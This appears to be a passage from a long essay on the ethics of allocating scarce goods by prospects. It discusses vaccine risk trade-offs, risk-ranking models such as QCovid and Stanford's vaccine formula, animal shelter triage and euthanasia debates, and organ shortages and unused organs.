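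A hospital that allocates beds among patients who look alike exposes them all to the same risk. If a model then separates them, some are known to lose out, and they have a stronger complaint than any patient had before. An administrator could avoid these complaints by not buying the model. Rüger and Steuwer would say that this changes nothing, because the patients with poor prospects were there all along. Frick can only say that ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as the test gets cheaper, so a hospital that could run it for a few dollars has little defense.

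Knowing who is at risk is most useful when it makes another option possible. If the government could produce both vaccines, it could test the children, give Vaccine 1 to the 1,000 and Vaccine 2 to the rest, and nobody would die. Health authorities do something like this when they set an age limit for a vaccine.

### The rotavirus withdrawal

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in infants. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. Trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had found five cases of a bowel obstruction called intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. In July 1999, after 15 reported cases, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to postpone vaccination (*Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*).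 CDC investigators then estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra obstructions per 10,000 infants, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. That October an advisory committee withdrew its recommendation for the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

About four million American children are born each year, so vaccinating all of them would have caused 400 to 800 bowel obstructions annually. Almost all children recover with prompt treatment. If one case in a hundred were fatal, the vaccine would have killed four to eight children a year, while rotavirus was killing 20 to 60. The vaccine might therefore have prevented more deaths than it caused, even in America. The case for withdrawing it was that parents could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids by mouth, which was a safer way to save many of the same children.

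That reasoning did not apply in countries where many families could not reach treatment. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) puts rotavirus deaths in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year. Bhan and Green accept that withdrawing the vaccine was prudent in the United States, but argue that failing to test and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths.

Later vaccines also cause obstructions, though less often. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) modeled their use in 135 low- and middle-income countries. A three-dose schedule would prevent about 74,000 rotavirus deaths among the children born in one year and cause about 201 deaths from obstruction, or 369 prevented for each one caused. With pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, the ratio fell to 168. If the first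 vaccine had been ten times as dangerous as these, it would still have prevented about 37 deaths for each one it caused.

Ex post contractualists can accept this vaccine too. The strongest complaint is death whichever policy a government adopts, and many contractualists decide between equally strong complaints by counting how many people have them. The disagreement over Frick's case matters in practice only when the side effect is worse than the disease the vaccine prevents.

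Some people would still object that doctors who vaccinate cause the 201 deaths, while doctors who withhold the vaccine merely fail to prevent the 74,000. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* acknowledges that a death caused by intervening may seem worse than one caused by not intervening, but cites evidence that people may regret illness after withholding a vaccine as much as they regret side effects. The objection is much weaker here than in the case of the surgeon and the healthy visitor, because each vaccinated child stood to gain from the vaccine.

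Manufacturers of rotavirus vaccines wanted infants to have their first dose before 15 weeks and their last before 32 weeks, to limit bowel obstructions. Children in poor countries often reach a clinic later than that and would have gone unvaccinated. The World Health Organization recommended dropping the limits where rotavirus kills many children, after a modelling study estimated that doing so would prevent 154 deaths for each one it caused.

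### AstraZeneca's age limits

By the end of March 2021, British regulators had received 79 reports of unusual blood clots with low platelet counts after about 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Nineteen of these people had died. For every 100,000 people vaccinated, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge compared the risk of such clots with the number of intensive care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks.

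| Age | Admissions prevented, spring 2021 infection rate | Admissions prevented, winter peak | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

For people in their twenties, the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks at the winter peak. By spring the risks were slightly greater, although the vaccine had not changed. On April 7, the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine where one was available. In May they raised the age to 40.

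The calculation leaves out the protection that young adults gave others by getting vaccinated. A committee that counted every benefit equally might have kept offering them AstraZeneca's vaccine for the sake of older people. By excluding that benefit, the advisers kept to a standard close to Frick's, under which the vaccine had to be worth taking for the person receiving it. They could do this because the country had other vaccines and young people mainly faced a delay. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines, stopped using AstraZeneca's altogether in April, but many poorer countries had little else to offer.

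Such a limit can change quickly. In January, Germany's vaccine commission recommended the vaccine only for people under 65 because the trials had included too few older people. By the end of March, it was recommending the same vaccine mainly for people over 60 because of the clots.

### Polio drops

Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. The drops are cheap, need no syringe, and stop the virus spreading through the gut. Recipients can also pass the weakened virus to people around them, immunizing some. Very rarely, the weakened virus paralyzes someone. In the United States this happened about once per 2.4 million doses distributed, or to eight or nine people a year, and continued for two decades after wild polio stopped spreading there in 1979. Between 1997 and 2000 the country switched to an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio but does less to stop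 transmission.

Frick's argument about a single child is harder to apply here. Some of the people paralyzed by the weakened virus had never taken it and caught it from a vaccinated child. Also, once wild polio is rare, each family does best if its own child has the injection while other children take the drops. Not every family can do this, so the argument has to be about whole policies. In a country where polio is circulating, a child has better prospects if everyone takes the drops than if nobody does. Once the wild virus is gone and the country can afford injections, a child has better prospects if everyone switches to them.

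Bhan and Green defend the continued use of the drops where polio was still spreading, arguing that public health may accept some risk if the benefit is real and no less harmful method would achieve it. The harm has since become clearer. Where few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus in the drops can circulate long enough to regain its strength, and from 2017 to 2024 such strains paralyzed more people each year than the wild virus did. The remedy is usually to vaccinate more children, using a newer version of the drops whose virus is less likely to regain its strength.

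Polio vaccination also provides a real case of Frick's expensive test. Children with certain immune deficiencies are thousands of times more likely than others to be paralyzed by the drops. If a country tests newborns for these deficiencies, doctors can give the affected children the injection instead. Where the country can't afford testing, health officials know that some children are at higher risk but can't identify them.

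*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why people injured by a risk imposed on them should be fully compensated. In its example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. On that view, his complaint is only against the one in a million risk he faced, so he would be owed one dollar for an injury valued at a million dollars. Vaccinated people have an argument for compensation that Jeb lacks, because they would probably choose a program with insurance over one without it. Someone who caught polio from a neighbor's vaccinated child is closer to Jeb's position. Britain pays a flat £120,000 to people severely disabled by a vaccine, and the United States has run a no-fault compensation program since 1988.

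### Too few doses

A health service with a limited budget may have to choose between treating one dying patient and vaccinating many people who might fall ill. Frick considers a trapped miner, Jones. Rescuing him would use up the money for safety work that would cut another 100 miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim. With 1,000 miners the safety work would save 20, and Frick concedes that his view then goes too far and needs to be supplemented by other principles. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, however, argues that contractualism requires vaccination whenever it would leave more people alive.

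Choosing whom to vaccinate first raises a different difficulty, because the people most likely to die are often not the ones most likely to spread the infection. Suppose there are 1,000 doses of a perfect vaccine. Among older people, 10% will catch the virus in the coming months, 5% of those infected will die, and few will pass it on. Vaccinating 1,000 of them saves five lives. Among young adults, 20% will catch it and almost none will die. Vaccinating 1,000 of them prevents 200 infections, which saves five lives only if those infections would have led to 100 more among older people. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, the 200 would lead to about 800 further infections (200 × 0.8, then × 0.8 again, and so on). The two policies save the same number of lives if one in eight of these would have been among older people.

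In late 2020 nobody knew whether the COVID-19 vaccines prevented transmission, because the main trials had measured illness, so protecting those most likely to die was the safer choice. Kate Bubar and colleagues, in a modelling study in *Science* in January 2021, found that vaccinating adults aged 20 to 49 first would usually prevent the most infections, while vaccinating people over 60 first would save the most lives and, in most scenarios, the most years of life. British actuaries estimated that preventing one death would take 20 vaccinations among care home residents, compared with about 8,000 among people aged 50 to 54. Indonesia began with health workers and working-age adults, partly because there was little data on the use of its purchased vaccine in older people.

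The vaccine shortage was temporary, which weakens Persad and colleagues' objection to putting the sickest first. A 50-year-old who waited three months while care homes went first usually still got the vaccine, although some people died during those months.

A country can also stretch its supply by delaying second doses. On December 30, 2020, the United Kingdom lengthened the gap between doses from three or four weeks to as much as 12. Two doses of Pfizer's vaccine were 95% effective against illness. The published figure for one dose was 52%, but that included the days before immunity had developed, and the government's advisers estimated about 89% protection from the third week. Two million doses would protect 950,000 people if a million people received two each. If two million people received one each, the doses would protect about 1.04 million at 52% effectiveness or 1.78 million at 89%.

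The risk of delaying second Covid doses was that protection might fade, since Pfizer had no trial data on a single dose beyond three weeks. The British Medical Association also thought the delay unfair to vulnerable patients who already had appointments for their second dose. These patients resembled someone whose ventilator a hospital reassigns, except that they kept their first dose and waited longer for the second. A 2023 modeling study by Natsuko Imai and colleagues estimated that the longer gap had prevented about 10,100 deaths in England by September 2021. In October 2022 the international group that manages emergency cholera vaccine went further and cut its standard course from two doses to one.

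Vaccine doses were scarce at the start of a recent Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When health officials declared the outbreak in Kasai province on September 4, 2025, the country had 2,000 doses in Kinshasa. The first 400 went to the town of Bulape, for health workers and people who had been in contact with patients. International partners soon approved about 45,000 more. The outbreak ended on December 1, after 64 cases and 45 deaths.

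Ring vaccination, in which health workers trace and vaccinate the contacts of infected people, largely avoids the choice between vaccinating those likely to die and those likely to spread infection. Someone who has just nursed an Ebola patient is more likely than a stranger both to die of the disease and to spread it. The method depends on tracing contacts, which was impossible for COVID-19 once millions had it.

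### QCovid

Britain ranked most people for COVID-19 vaccines by age, with separate places in the order for care home residents, health workers and people with certain illnesses. Age predicted death well but missed some younger people with several smaller risks. Researchers at Oxford and other universities built a model, QCovid, to find them. They fitted it to the records of about six million English adults from the first wave and tested it on another two million. Its inputs included age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, illnesses, medication and the deprivation of a person's neighborhood. In the test, the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for about three-quarters of the COVID-19 deaths.

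In February 2021 the government ran the model on patients' records and added about 1.7 million people in England to its list of the most vulnerable. Many were over 70 and had already been offered a vaccine, but about 820,000 younger adults moved up the queue. The model could only raise a person's priority, so an error delayed other people slightly but removed nobody from the list.

QCovid raised the estimated risk, and so the priority, of ethnic groups with higher death rates, whereas race had the opposite effect in the old American kidney equation. Ethnicity is a crude stand-in for jobs, housing and health care, and it assigns the same extra risk to a surgeon and a bus driver from the same group. But leaving it out would have underestimated the danger to many people in the groups with higher death rates.

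In March 2020 the government told the most vulnerable patients to stay at home, and those who did so were less likely to catch the virus. A model fitted to their records may therefore underrate their risk, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. QCovid also predicted the risk of death without the vaccine and left out how much the vaccine would help, so it measured urgency rather than benefit. Ranking by urgency and ranking by benefit gave a similar order for most people, but patients with weak immune systems could have a very high risk and respond poorly to a dose.

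### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a formula to rank its staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are physicians in training, did much of the bedside care for COVID-19 patients. ProPublica reported that seven of them were on the list, along with some administrators and doctors who worked from home.

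The formula, which *MIT Technology Review* published, was a sum of points. Staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under got extra points, which excluded most residents. Other points depended on how many people in the employee's department and type of job had tested positive, and on that job's share of the hospital's tests. The formula did not record contact with infected patients, so an infection that an office worker caught at a family dinner counted the same as one caught on a ward. Residents rotate between departments and had no fixed one on file, so they did not get the points for where they worked. The state's guidelines put residents in the top tier, but the formula treated this as only one term in the sum.

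This example uses invented points to show how these inputs combine. It compares a 30-year-old resident who works on a COVID-19 ward with a 66-year-old manager who works from home.

| Input | Resident | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.5 |
| Infections in the department | 0 (none on file) | 0.4 |
| Infections in the type of job | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Job's share of tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| State guidelines | 0.5 | 0 |
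| **Total** | **0.8** | **1.3** |

If the ward had been on file and had added 0.6 to the resident's score, the total would have been 1.4 and the resident would have come first. Instead, the missing entry counted as zero, as though the resident worked where nobody was ill. QCovid's users had faced the same problem and had filled gaps in records with cautious values that raised the estimated risk.

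Residents protested on December 18, and a hospital director told them that the algorithm had not worked properly. In fact, it had worked as its designers wrote it, so the fault was in what they had chosen to count. Sorting the 5,000 names by job would have revealed the problem, without a better forecast. According to a letter from the chief residents, the hospital's leaders learned of the error that Tuesday and released the list on Thursday without changing it.

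## What does animal shelter triage show about ranking by prospects?

Staff at a crowded animal shelter may kill a dog that ranks too low, whereas Stanford's low-ranked residents had to wait for a vaccine. Shelters openly do things that hospitals are not allowed to do, so they show how far people will accept ranking by prospects when the candidates are not human.

About 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters and rescues in 2025, according to *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* from the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA). People adopted 4.2 million, and staff euthanized about 597,000, including 320,000 dogs. The ASPCA puts the euthanasia rate at 8%, down from 10% in 2019. Since 597,000 is about 10% of 5.8 million, the 8% rate is probably based on a total that includes some animals more than once because shelters transferred them. The ASPCA's *Shelter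 Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) gives a wider total of 757,000 "non-live outcomes," which also includes animals that died or went missing in care.

None of these totals separates animals killed for space from animals killed to end their suffering. Best Friends Animal Society, a charity that campaigns against shelter killing, assumes that at most 10% of animals are too ill or too dangerous to place, and it calls a shelter "no-kill" if it saves at least 90%. Its *New Data Shows Sharpest Drop in U.S. Animal Shelter Deaths Since 2020* reports that 68% of shelters did so in 2025. Wagopedia's *Shelter Lifesaving by State* (2026) gives the charity's figure of 396,000 animals killed that year. This appears to be the number of extra animals shelters would have had to save for all of them to reach 90%, so it is only a rough estimate of killing for space. A shelter that takes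 in many badly injured animals could miss the target without killing any for space.

Pressure on shelters is uneven. In government shelters, 15% of dogs had a non-live outcome in 2024, according to Shelter Animals Count, the national database. In August 2026, the San Diego Humane Society was at 171% of its capacity for dogs (KPBS, *Humane society at 171% capacity for dogs*, 2026). Ten days later, *Metro Atlanta animal shelters* (Spruill, 2026) reported that two counties there were killing dogs to make space.

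### Who gets a kennel

A shelter's "capacity for care" is the number of animals its staff can look after humanely. Best Friends Animal Society's *The Importance of Maximizing 'Capacity for Care'* (2024) allows 15 minutes a day to feed and clean up after each animal. A hundred animals need 25 hours a day, or just over three people on eight-hour shifts. Length of stay affects how many animals a shelter can admit as much as the number of kennels does. If dogs stay 20 days on average, a shelter with 100 kennels can admit five a day. If they stay 25 days, it can admit only four, and someone has to decide what happens to the fifth. The ASPCA reports that large dogs in particular now wait longer for a home than they did five years ago.

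Open-admission shelters accept every animal, so when they fill up they must find foster homes, move animals elsewhere or kill some. Limited-admission shelters can refuse new arrivals, and they kill less often. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) drew severe criticism for killing large numbers of animals at its shelter. It replied that many were beyond help when they arrived, and that only shelters that turn animals away can maintain a no-kill policy, as Giroux (2023) recounts in *The Ethics of Animal Shelters*.

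Under managed intake, staff assess each case before the animal arrives. They admit injured and dangerous animals at once and offer an appointment or help outside the shelter for the others. Hurley (2022) argues in *The Evolving Role of Triage and Appointment-Based Admission* that many animals do better if they never enter a shelter. Lost dogs are more than 11 times as likely to get back to their owners through a neighborhood search or on their own as through a shelter, and lost cats are more than 40 times as likely.

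In 2020, when the pandemic pushed many American shelters toward admitting animals by appointment, intake fell 22% and euthanasia fell 49%, so euthanasia per admitted animal fell by about a third (0.51 ÷ 0.78 = 0.65). Hurley thinks staff could do more for each animal because there were fewer of them. But the pandemic changed much else, and these figures leave out the animals that shelters did not admit, just as waiting-list statistics leave out patients whom hospitals never list.

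### Martin's eight criteria

Under managed intake, shelters sort animals by urgency at admission. Once a shelter is full, staff also have to decide which of the animals inside to treat, keep or kill. In *Decision-making under non-ideal circumstances*, Angela Martin, a philosopher at the University of Basel, proposes that they draw on hospital triage. She starts from eight considerations that Susanne Jöbges and colleagues found in COVID-19 triage guidelines from around the world.

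| Criterion | Martin's version for shelters |
|---|---|
| Maximizing benefit | Look at quality of life and where the animal will live afterwards, as well as the number of animals kept alive |
| Justice | Do not favor a species for its own sake, but consider the chance of adoption |
| Medical criteria | Balance short-term and long-term prognosis against the cost of treatment |
| Life span | Use it only to choose between animals that are otherwise alike |
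| Fair decisions | Have two staff members decide, including a veterinarian, and explain the reasons to the caregivers |
| Patient's will | Watch whether the animal resists treatment, and let people who know it speak for it |
| Re-evaluation | Review each case, and stop treatment if the resources would do more good elsewhere |
| Staff support | Assign responsibility clearly and help staff cope with the emotional strain |

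She departs furthest from hospital practice on adoption. If two strays are alike in health and chances of survival, she thinks a shelter may take the one whose species is more likely to find a home, because each adoption frees a place. A kennel that houses small dogs for 10 days each can serve 36 in a year, while one that houses large dogs for 60 days each can serve six. The same arithmetic applies to ventilators, since a patient who needs one for three weeks uses as much machine time as three who need it for a week each. It doesn't apply to livers, because surgeons cannot pass them on to the next patient.

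The argument works only while kennel space is what limits adoptions. If a town has 1,000 homeless dogs and 600 people willing to adopt one, 400 dogs will go without a home no matter how quickly kennels free up. Preferring small dogs then changes which dogs find homes but not how many.

Martin rejects ranking by life-years, partly because it discriminates by age. But she recognizes that kittens are probably easier to place, so counting the chance of adoption makes age a factor again, though she accepts that some older animals appeal to people who want a calm pet or a shorter commitment.

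She also thinks shelters may give priority to animals with a history of abuse, even if this yields fewer quality-adjusted life years, because they are worse off and because humans owe them compensation. But the burden of this compensation falls on the animal that loses its place, which harmed nobody. Staff at the Montreal animal protection society, who worked with Martin and other philosophers on Giroux's volume, worried about how much money went to individual animals rescued from cruelty. The philosophers advised giving each department its own budget, so that spending on rescue cases would not reduce funds for the others.

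Martin even accepts preferring dogs to cats if their prospects are equal, since dogs do better on plant-based food and fewer farm animals would die to feed them. She also permits staff to take a kennel or treatment from one animal if another would gain more from it, which may mean killing the first animal. The German triage statute forbade hospitals to reallocate treatment between patients in this way.

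### When "adoptable" means popular

The ASPCA's *Position Statement on Responsibilities of Animal Shelters* avoids the word "adoptable." Someone could apply the word to any animal that a person will take, however dangerous, or define it so narrowly that it excuses killing healthy animals. Unlike a medical prognosis, a forecast of adoption predicts what other people will want.

Lisa Gunter and colleagues showed in 2016 that a dog's adoption prospects may depend little on the dog itself. Dogs a shelter had labeled pit bulls waited more than three times as long for a home as similar-looking dogs with another label. When a Florida shelter removed breed names from its kennel cards, more of its pit bulls found homes. The labels are also unreliable. In a 2015 study, staff at four shelters classed 62 of 120 dogs as pit bull types, but DNA tests confirmed only 25.

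Statistical models learn these preferences. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption website, ran a public competition in 2019 to predict how quickly pets would find homes from their online profiles. The winning model scored about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a 2021 competition to predict a photo's popularity on a scale of 1 to 100, the winner was typically off by about 17 points, compared with about 20 for guessing the average every time. Later models may well do better, but a perfect forecast of popularity would still favor the animals people already like. PetFinder.my wanted the forecasts to help rescuers improve their photos and profiles, but they would do far more harm if a shelter used them to choose which animals to kill.

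Best Friends Animal Society recommends a similar use of predictions. Staff usually know on the first day which animals will be slow to place, such as cats with certain viruses and dogs with blocky heads. The charity advises immediately starting the extra work of finding them homes, instead of waiting two months. It also advises moving puppies and kittens through quickly, so that staff have more time for the others.

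### Testing dogs for aggression

A shelter also has to consider whether a dog will hurt someone. Many shelters test for this, for example by reaching for a dog's food bowl with an artificial hand. In 2013, Amy Marder and colleagues checked the food test by asking the owners of 97 adopted dogs how the dogs behaved at home.

| | Guarded food at home | Did not guard food at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
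| Guarded food in the shelter | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Did not guard food in the shelter | 17 | 60 | 77 |

Of the 20 dogs that failed the test, 9 (45%) did not guard food at home, and the test missed 17 of the 28 dogs (61%) that did. The study covered only adopted dogs, so it could not show how the dogs that staff judged too aggressive to place would have behaved in a home. The same problem arises when doctors deny patients treatment, because nobody can then observe the outcome that might have shown the forecast was wrong.

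Passing a temperament test doesn't guarantee good behavior either. E'Lise Christensen and colleagues followed 67 shelter dogs that had passed one, and about 41% later lunged, growled, snapped or bit. Most of this behavior is much less serious than an attack. Serious attacks are rare, and Gary Patronek and Janis Bradley argued in 2016 that most dogs that fail the tests will therefore be harmless, which makes the tests no better than flipping a coin.

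For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 dogs would one day injure somebody, and a test correctly classifies 80% of the dangerous dogs and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 dangerous dogs and 180 harmless ones, so 69% of the flagged dogs are harmless. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, 96% of the flagged dogs would be harmless.

This is a strong argument against killing a dog just because it failed, but a weaker one when the shelter has to choose between dogs, because the test still carries information. In the first example, a flagged dog has a 31% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged dog has less than 3%. It is doubtful that this information helps in practice. In a 2018 study by Heather Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues, nine shelters stopped testing for food guarding for two months. While the shelters were testing, dogs that failed were more likely to die in the shelter. When the testing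 stopped, injuries to staff, volunteers and adopters did not increase. There were only 104 injuries over the whole study, which covered 14,180 dogs.

### What if they were humans?

In *What If They Were Humans?*, another chapter of Giroux's volume, the philosopher François Jaquet (2023) proposes testing any rule about animals by asking what we would think of it if the animals were humans with the same mental abilities and interests. Dogs would then resemble young children, so the test doesn't imply that dogs should vote, but it does seem to condemn killing them for space. If an orphanage made room for new arrivals by killing children who had waited too long for adoption, nearly everyone would be horrified and would want it to turn new children away instead.

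Jaquet nevertheless defends open admission with killing. He argues that societies mostly respect their duties to children but not their duties to animals, and that a policy for such conditions must be feasible, reduce the worst injustices and move society toward something better. An open-admission shelter can spare many more animals from dying alone of hunger, disease or injury than a no-kill shelter can protect, because a no-kill shelter admits few. Publicity about the killing might also discourage people from abandoning pets. He concludes that the killing itself is not wrong, and that the people who abandoned the animals and the governments that failed to protect them acted wrongly.

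Bad conditions probably do not justify this conclusion, because people have faced similar conditions with children. London's Foundling Hospital, which opened in 1741, could not take all the babies whose mothers were unable to keep them. From 1742 it made the mothers draw colored balls from a bag. It admitted a healthy baby if the mother drew a white ball and turned the baby away if she drew a black one. In 1756 Parliament paid the hospital to accept every baby. Almost 15,000 arrived in less than four years, and about two-thirds of them died. The hospital then went back to limiting admissions. It could have made room by killing the babies least likely to survive, but hardly anyone would defend that, even in those conditions.

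Jaquet could reply that a dog loses less by dying than a baby does. But then the difference between the cases lies in what dogs and babies have at stake, not in bad conditions. He also chooses between policies by comparing the total harm under each, which a side constraint would forbid if it led to killing. His case depends on what happens to the animals that a shelter refuses. It is strongest where they would starve on the street, and weaker where, as Hurley found, many would get home or stay with their owners with some help.

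Angie Pepper, who edited the volume with Valéry Giroux and Kristin Voigt, takes a position between the orphanage test and Jaquet's conclusion. She argues that staff at an underfunded open-admission shelter can be fully justified in killing an animal that could have had a reasonably good life, but that the killing still wrongs the animal. She blames the state for leaving shelters without the means to care for every animal, and holds the whole political community responsible. Jaquet and Pepper would therefore both permit a shelter worker to kill the animal, and both blame people outside the shelter. But Pepper thinks the killing itself wrongs the animal, while Jaquet thinks the wrong lies only in what led to it, such as an owner abandoning a dog. The staff whom Giroux's team interviewed often cried when they talked about animals they had been unable to help, but that doesn't show that Pepper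 is right, since doctors also grieve over decisions that wronged nobody.

### Utilitarianism for animals

Nozick, whose side constraints forbid the surgeon from killing the healthy visitor, described the usual attitude in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people." On this view, we may sacrifice an animal, but not a person, whenever others gain more than the victim loses. Nozick didn't think utilitarianism was the whole truth even about animals. He asked what we could say to beings from another galaxy, as far above us as we think we are above animals, who wanted to sacrifice us for their own larger benefits.

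Killing for space fits the phrase, but common practice is harsher in one respect. A consistent utilitarian would count the dog's loss in full when deciding whether to pay for another kennel, but few town councils do.

People who accept killing shelter animals for space but reject killing patients for organs can argue that animals lack the standing that would make the killing wrong. Kant's version of this argument depends on the ability to reason, which newborn babies also lack. Jaquet argues that belonging to the human species can't explain why babies have that standing. He imagines a species, *Almost sapiens*, that resembles us in everything except its classification, and nobody would think its members had fewer rights. Others say that a dog has a weaker interest in its own future than a person has. This is plausible, but it shows only that a dog's death should weigh less, not that dogs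 have no protection against being killed for others' benefit. Similarly, a person's short life expectancy doesn't permit a surgeon to take their organs.

The opposite conclusion is that killing for space is wrong and seems acceptable only because it is familiar. Jaquet gives reasons to distrust the feeling that animals matter little. People who love animals but eat them may play down animals' worth to avoid discomfort, and people tend to undervalue anyone outside their own group. These reasons weaken the intuition but don't prove it false. Anyone unsure which conclusion is right has good reason to avoid killing for space wherever foster homes, appointments or more money could prevent it.

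### Where the comparison breaks down

A shelter kills the animals it cannot keep, whereas a transplant list lets patients die of their disease. Martin suggests her proposal will seem less provocative to people who see no fundamental moral difference between killing and letting die. For people who do see one, an open-admission shelter is less like a transplant list than like taking a ventilator from Karl to give it to Lena. The closer match for a transplant list is a limited-admission shelter that fills its last kennel with the dog most likely to find a home. That choice seems much less disturbing than killing the dog already in the kennel, which suggests people object more to the killing than to the ranking.

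Animals also cannot agree to a policy, whereas Taurek's islanders might all accept in advance that their ship will go to the larger group. Caregivers can watch whether a sick animal resists treatment, as Martin proposes, but they cannot learn from this whether it would give up its kennel for another animal. Animals cannot fear a policy they don't know about. If hospitals killed patients for their organs, sick people would stay away, which is a practical reason to forbid the killing. That reason doesn't apply to dogs, but owners know what shelters do, and some may abandon a pet instead of bringing it in.

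Finally, a kennel is of little use to a dog unless someone eventually adopts it, while a transplanted liver's function doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the patient. But many American transplant programs are reluctant to list someone who has nobody to help them recover at home, because they expect patients without help to do worse. Like a forecast of adoption, this forecast depends partly on other people, and a hospital can change it by finding the patient a volunteer caregiver before deciding whom to list.

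## Does it matter how the scarcity came about?

Transplant networks, hospitals and crowded shelters all defend ranking by saying that someone has to go without. That is true when one liver arrives for three matching patients, but whether there had to be only one depends on earlier decisions, such as how much to spend and which donated organs to use.

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt distinguished first-order decisions, about how much of a resource there will be, from second-order decisions, about who gets it. They argued that a shortage often exists because a society is unwilling to give up enough other things to end it, rather than because the resource is absolutely limited.

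### How short are organs?

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, over 90,000 of them for a kidney. American hospitals performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). The United Kingdom had 4,602 transplants in the year to the end of March 2026, when 8,280 people were on the active waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026).

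Many donated organs never reach a patient. The American figures below come from OPTN/SRTR, and the British figures for unused organs come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *The National Organ Retrieval Service and Usage of Organs*.

| | United States, 2024 | United Kingdom, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys removed for transplant but not used | 29.3% | 12% |
| Livers removed for transplant but not used | 11.5% | 20% |
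| Liver transplants per 100 deceased donors | 63 | 62 |

Americans seem to waste far fewer livers, but the two countries get about the same number of transplants from each donor. The percentages leave out livers that surgeons decided not to remove. The United States had 3,908 of these in 2024.

That year American hospitals left about 9,100 recovered kidneys unused, while 8,644 adults came off the kidney waiting list because they had died or become too sick for a transplant. Some of the unused kidneys were too damaged to help anyone, so we can't conclude that using them all would have saved these patients. Nor would it have ended the shortage, because hospitals would have done about 36,800 adult kidney transplants instead of 27,660, while 49,249 adults joined the list.

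Britain's shortage of livers is much closer to being solved. In 2024/25, hospitals registered 1,117 patients and performed 883 transplants, a gap of 234, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025).

### Why surgeons refuse usable organs

A surgeon decides whether an organ is good enough for one patient, who may do better by waiting. Suppose a kidney from an elderly donor would last about eight years. A 35-year-old who can expect a better one within a few months may sensibly refuse it, while a 70-year-old on dialysis might gain a great deal. But each refusal takes time and a kidney on ice deteriorates, so after enough sensible refusals it may be unusable.

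About 30% of 280,041 American kidney candidates who had received at least one offer died or left the list without a transplant, according to a study described by Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Surgeons had refused 84% of the transplanted kidneys at least once, usually because they doubted the kidneys' quality. Sumit Mohan, one of the researchers, questions those refusals because 93% of transplanted kidneys still work after a year. But that success rate doesn't show that the kidneys would have suited the patients whose surgeons refused them.

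Hospitals also differ in skill and caution. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) cites a study that found a 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly patients got a kidney. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older, sicker donors. For years American regulators judged transplant programs mainly on survival a year after surgery, so surgeons had more to fear from a failed transplant than from a death on the waiting list. Since 2023 OPTN has also monitored how often programs accept the organs they are offered. AOPO's *U.S. Organ Procurement Organizations Achieve Record Organs Recovered and Transplanted in 2024* still blames federal rules for discouraging hospitals from accepting organs. AOPO represents the groups that recover organs, whose performance also depends on how many of those organs are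 used.

Some organs go unused because nobody suitable is waiting. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that the odds of going unused were about four times as high for livers from type AB donors as for type O livers. Only 2% of patients on the list had type AB. The researchers also found that centers may be declining some livers with a low risk of failure, although the study's measure of that risk relies on older transplants.

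### What would add organs

When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes without blood, and a surgeon looking at it on ice cannot tell how badly it is damaged. In a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion, a machine pumps oxygenated blood through the liver for about two hours while it is still in the donor's body. This gives the liver a chance to recover and lets doctors test it before removing it.

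In July 2026 NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, recommended the procedure in draft guidance. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* gives an estimate of 150 extra transplants a year and reports that 58% of the 727 livers donated after circulatory death in 2024/25 were not used. But 727 is the total number of donors after circulatory death that year, so the 58% must include livers that surgeons never removed.

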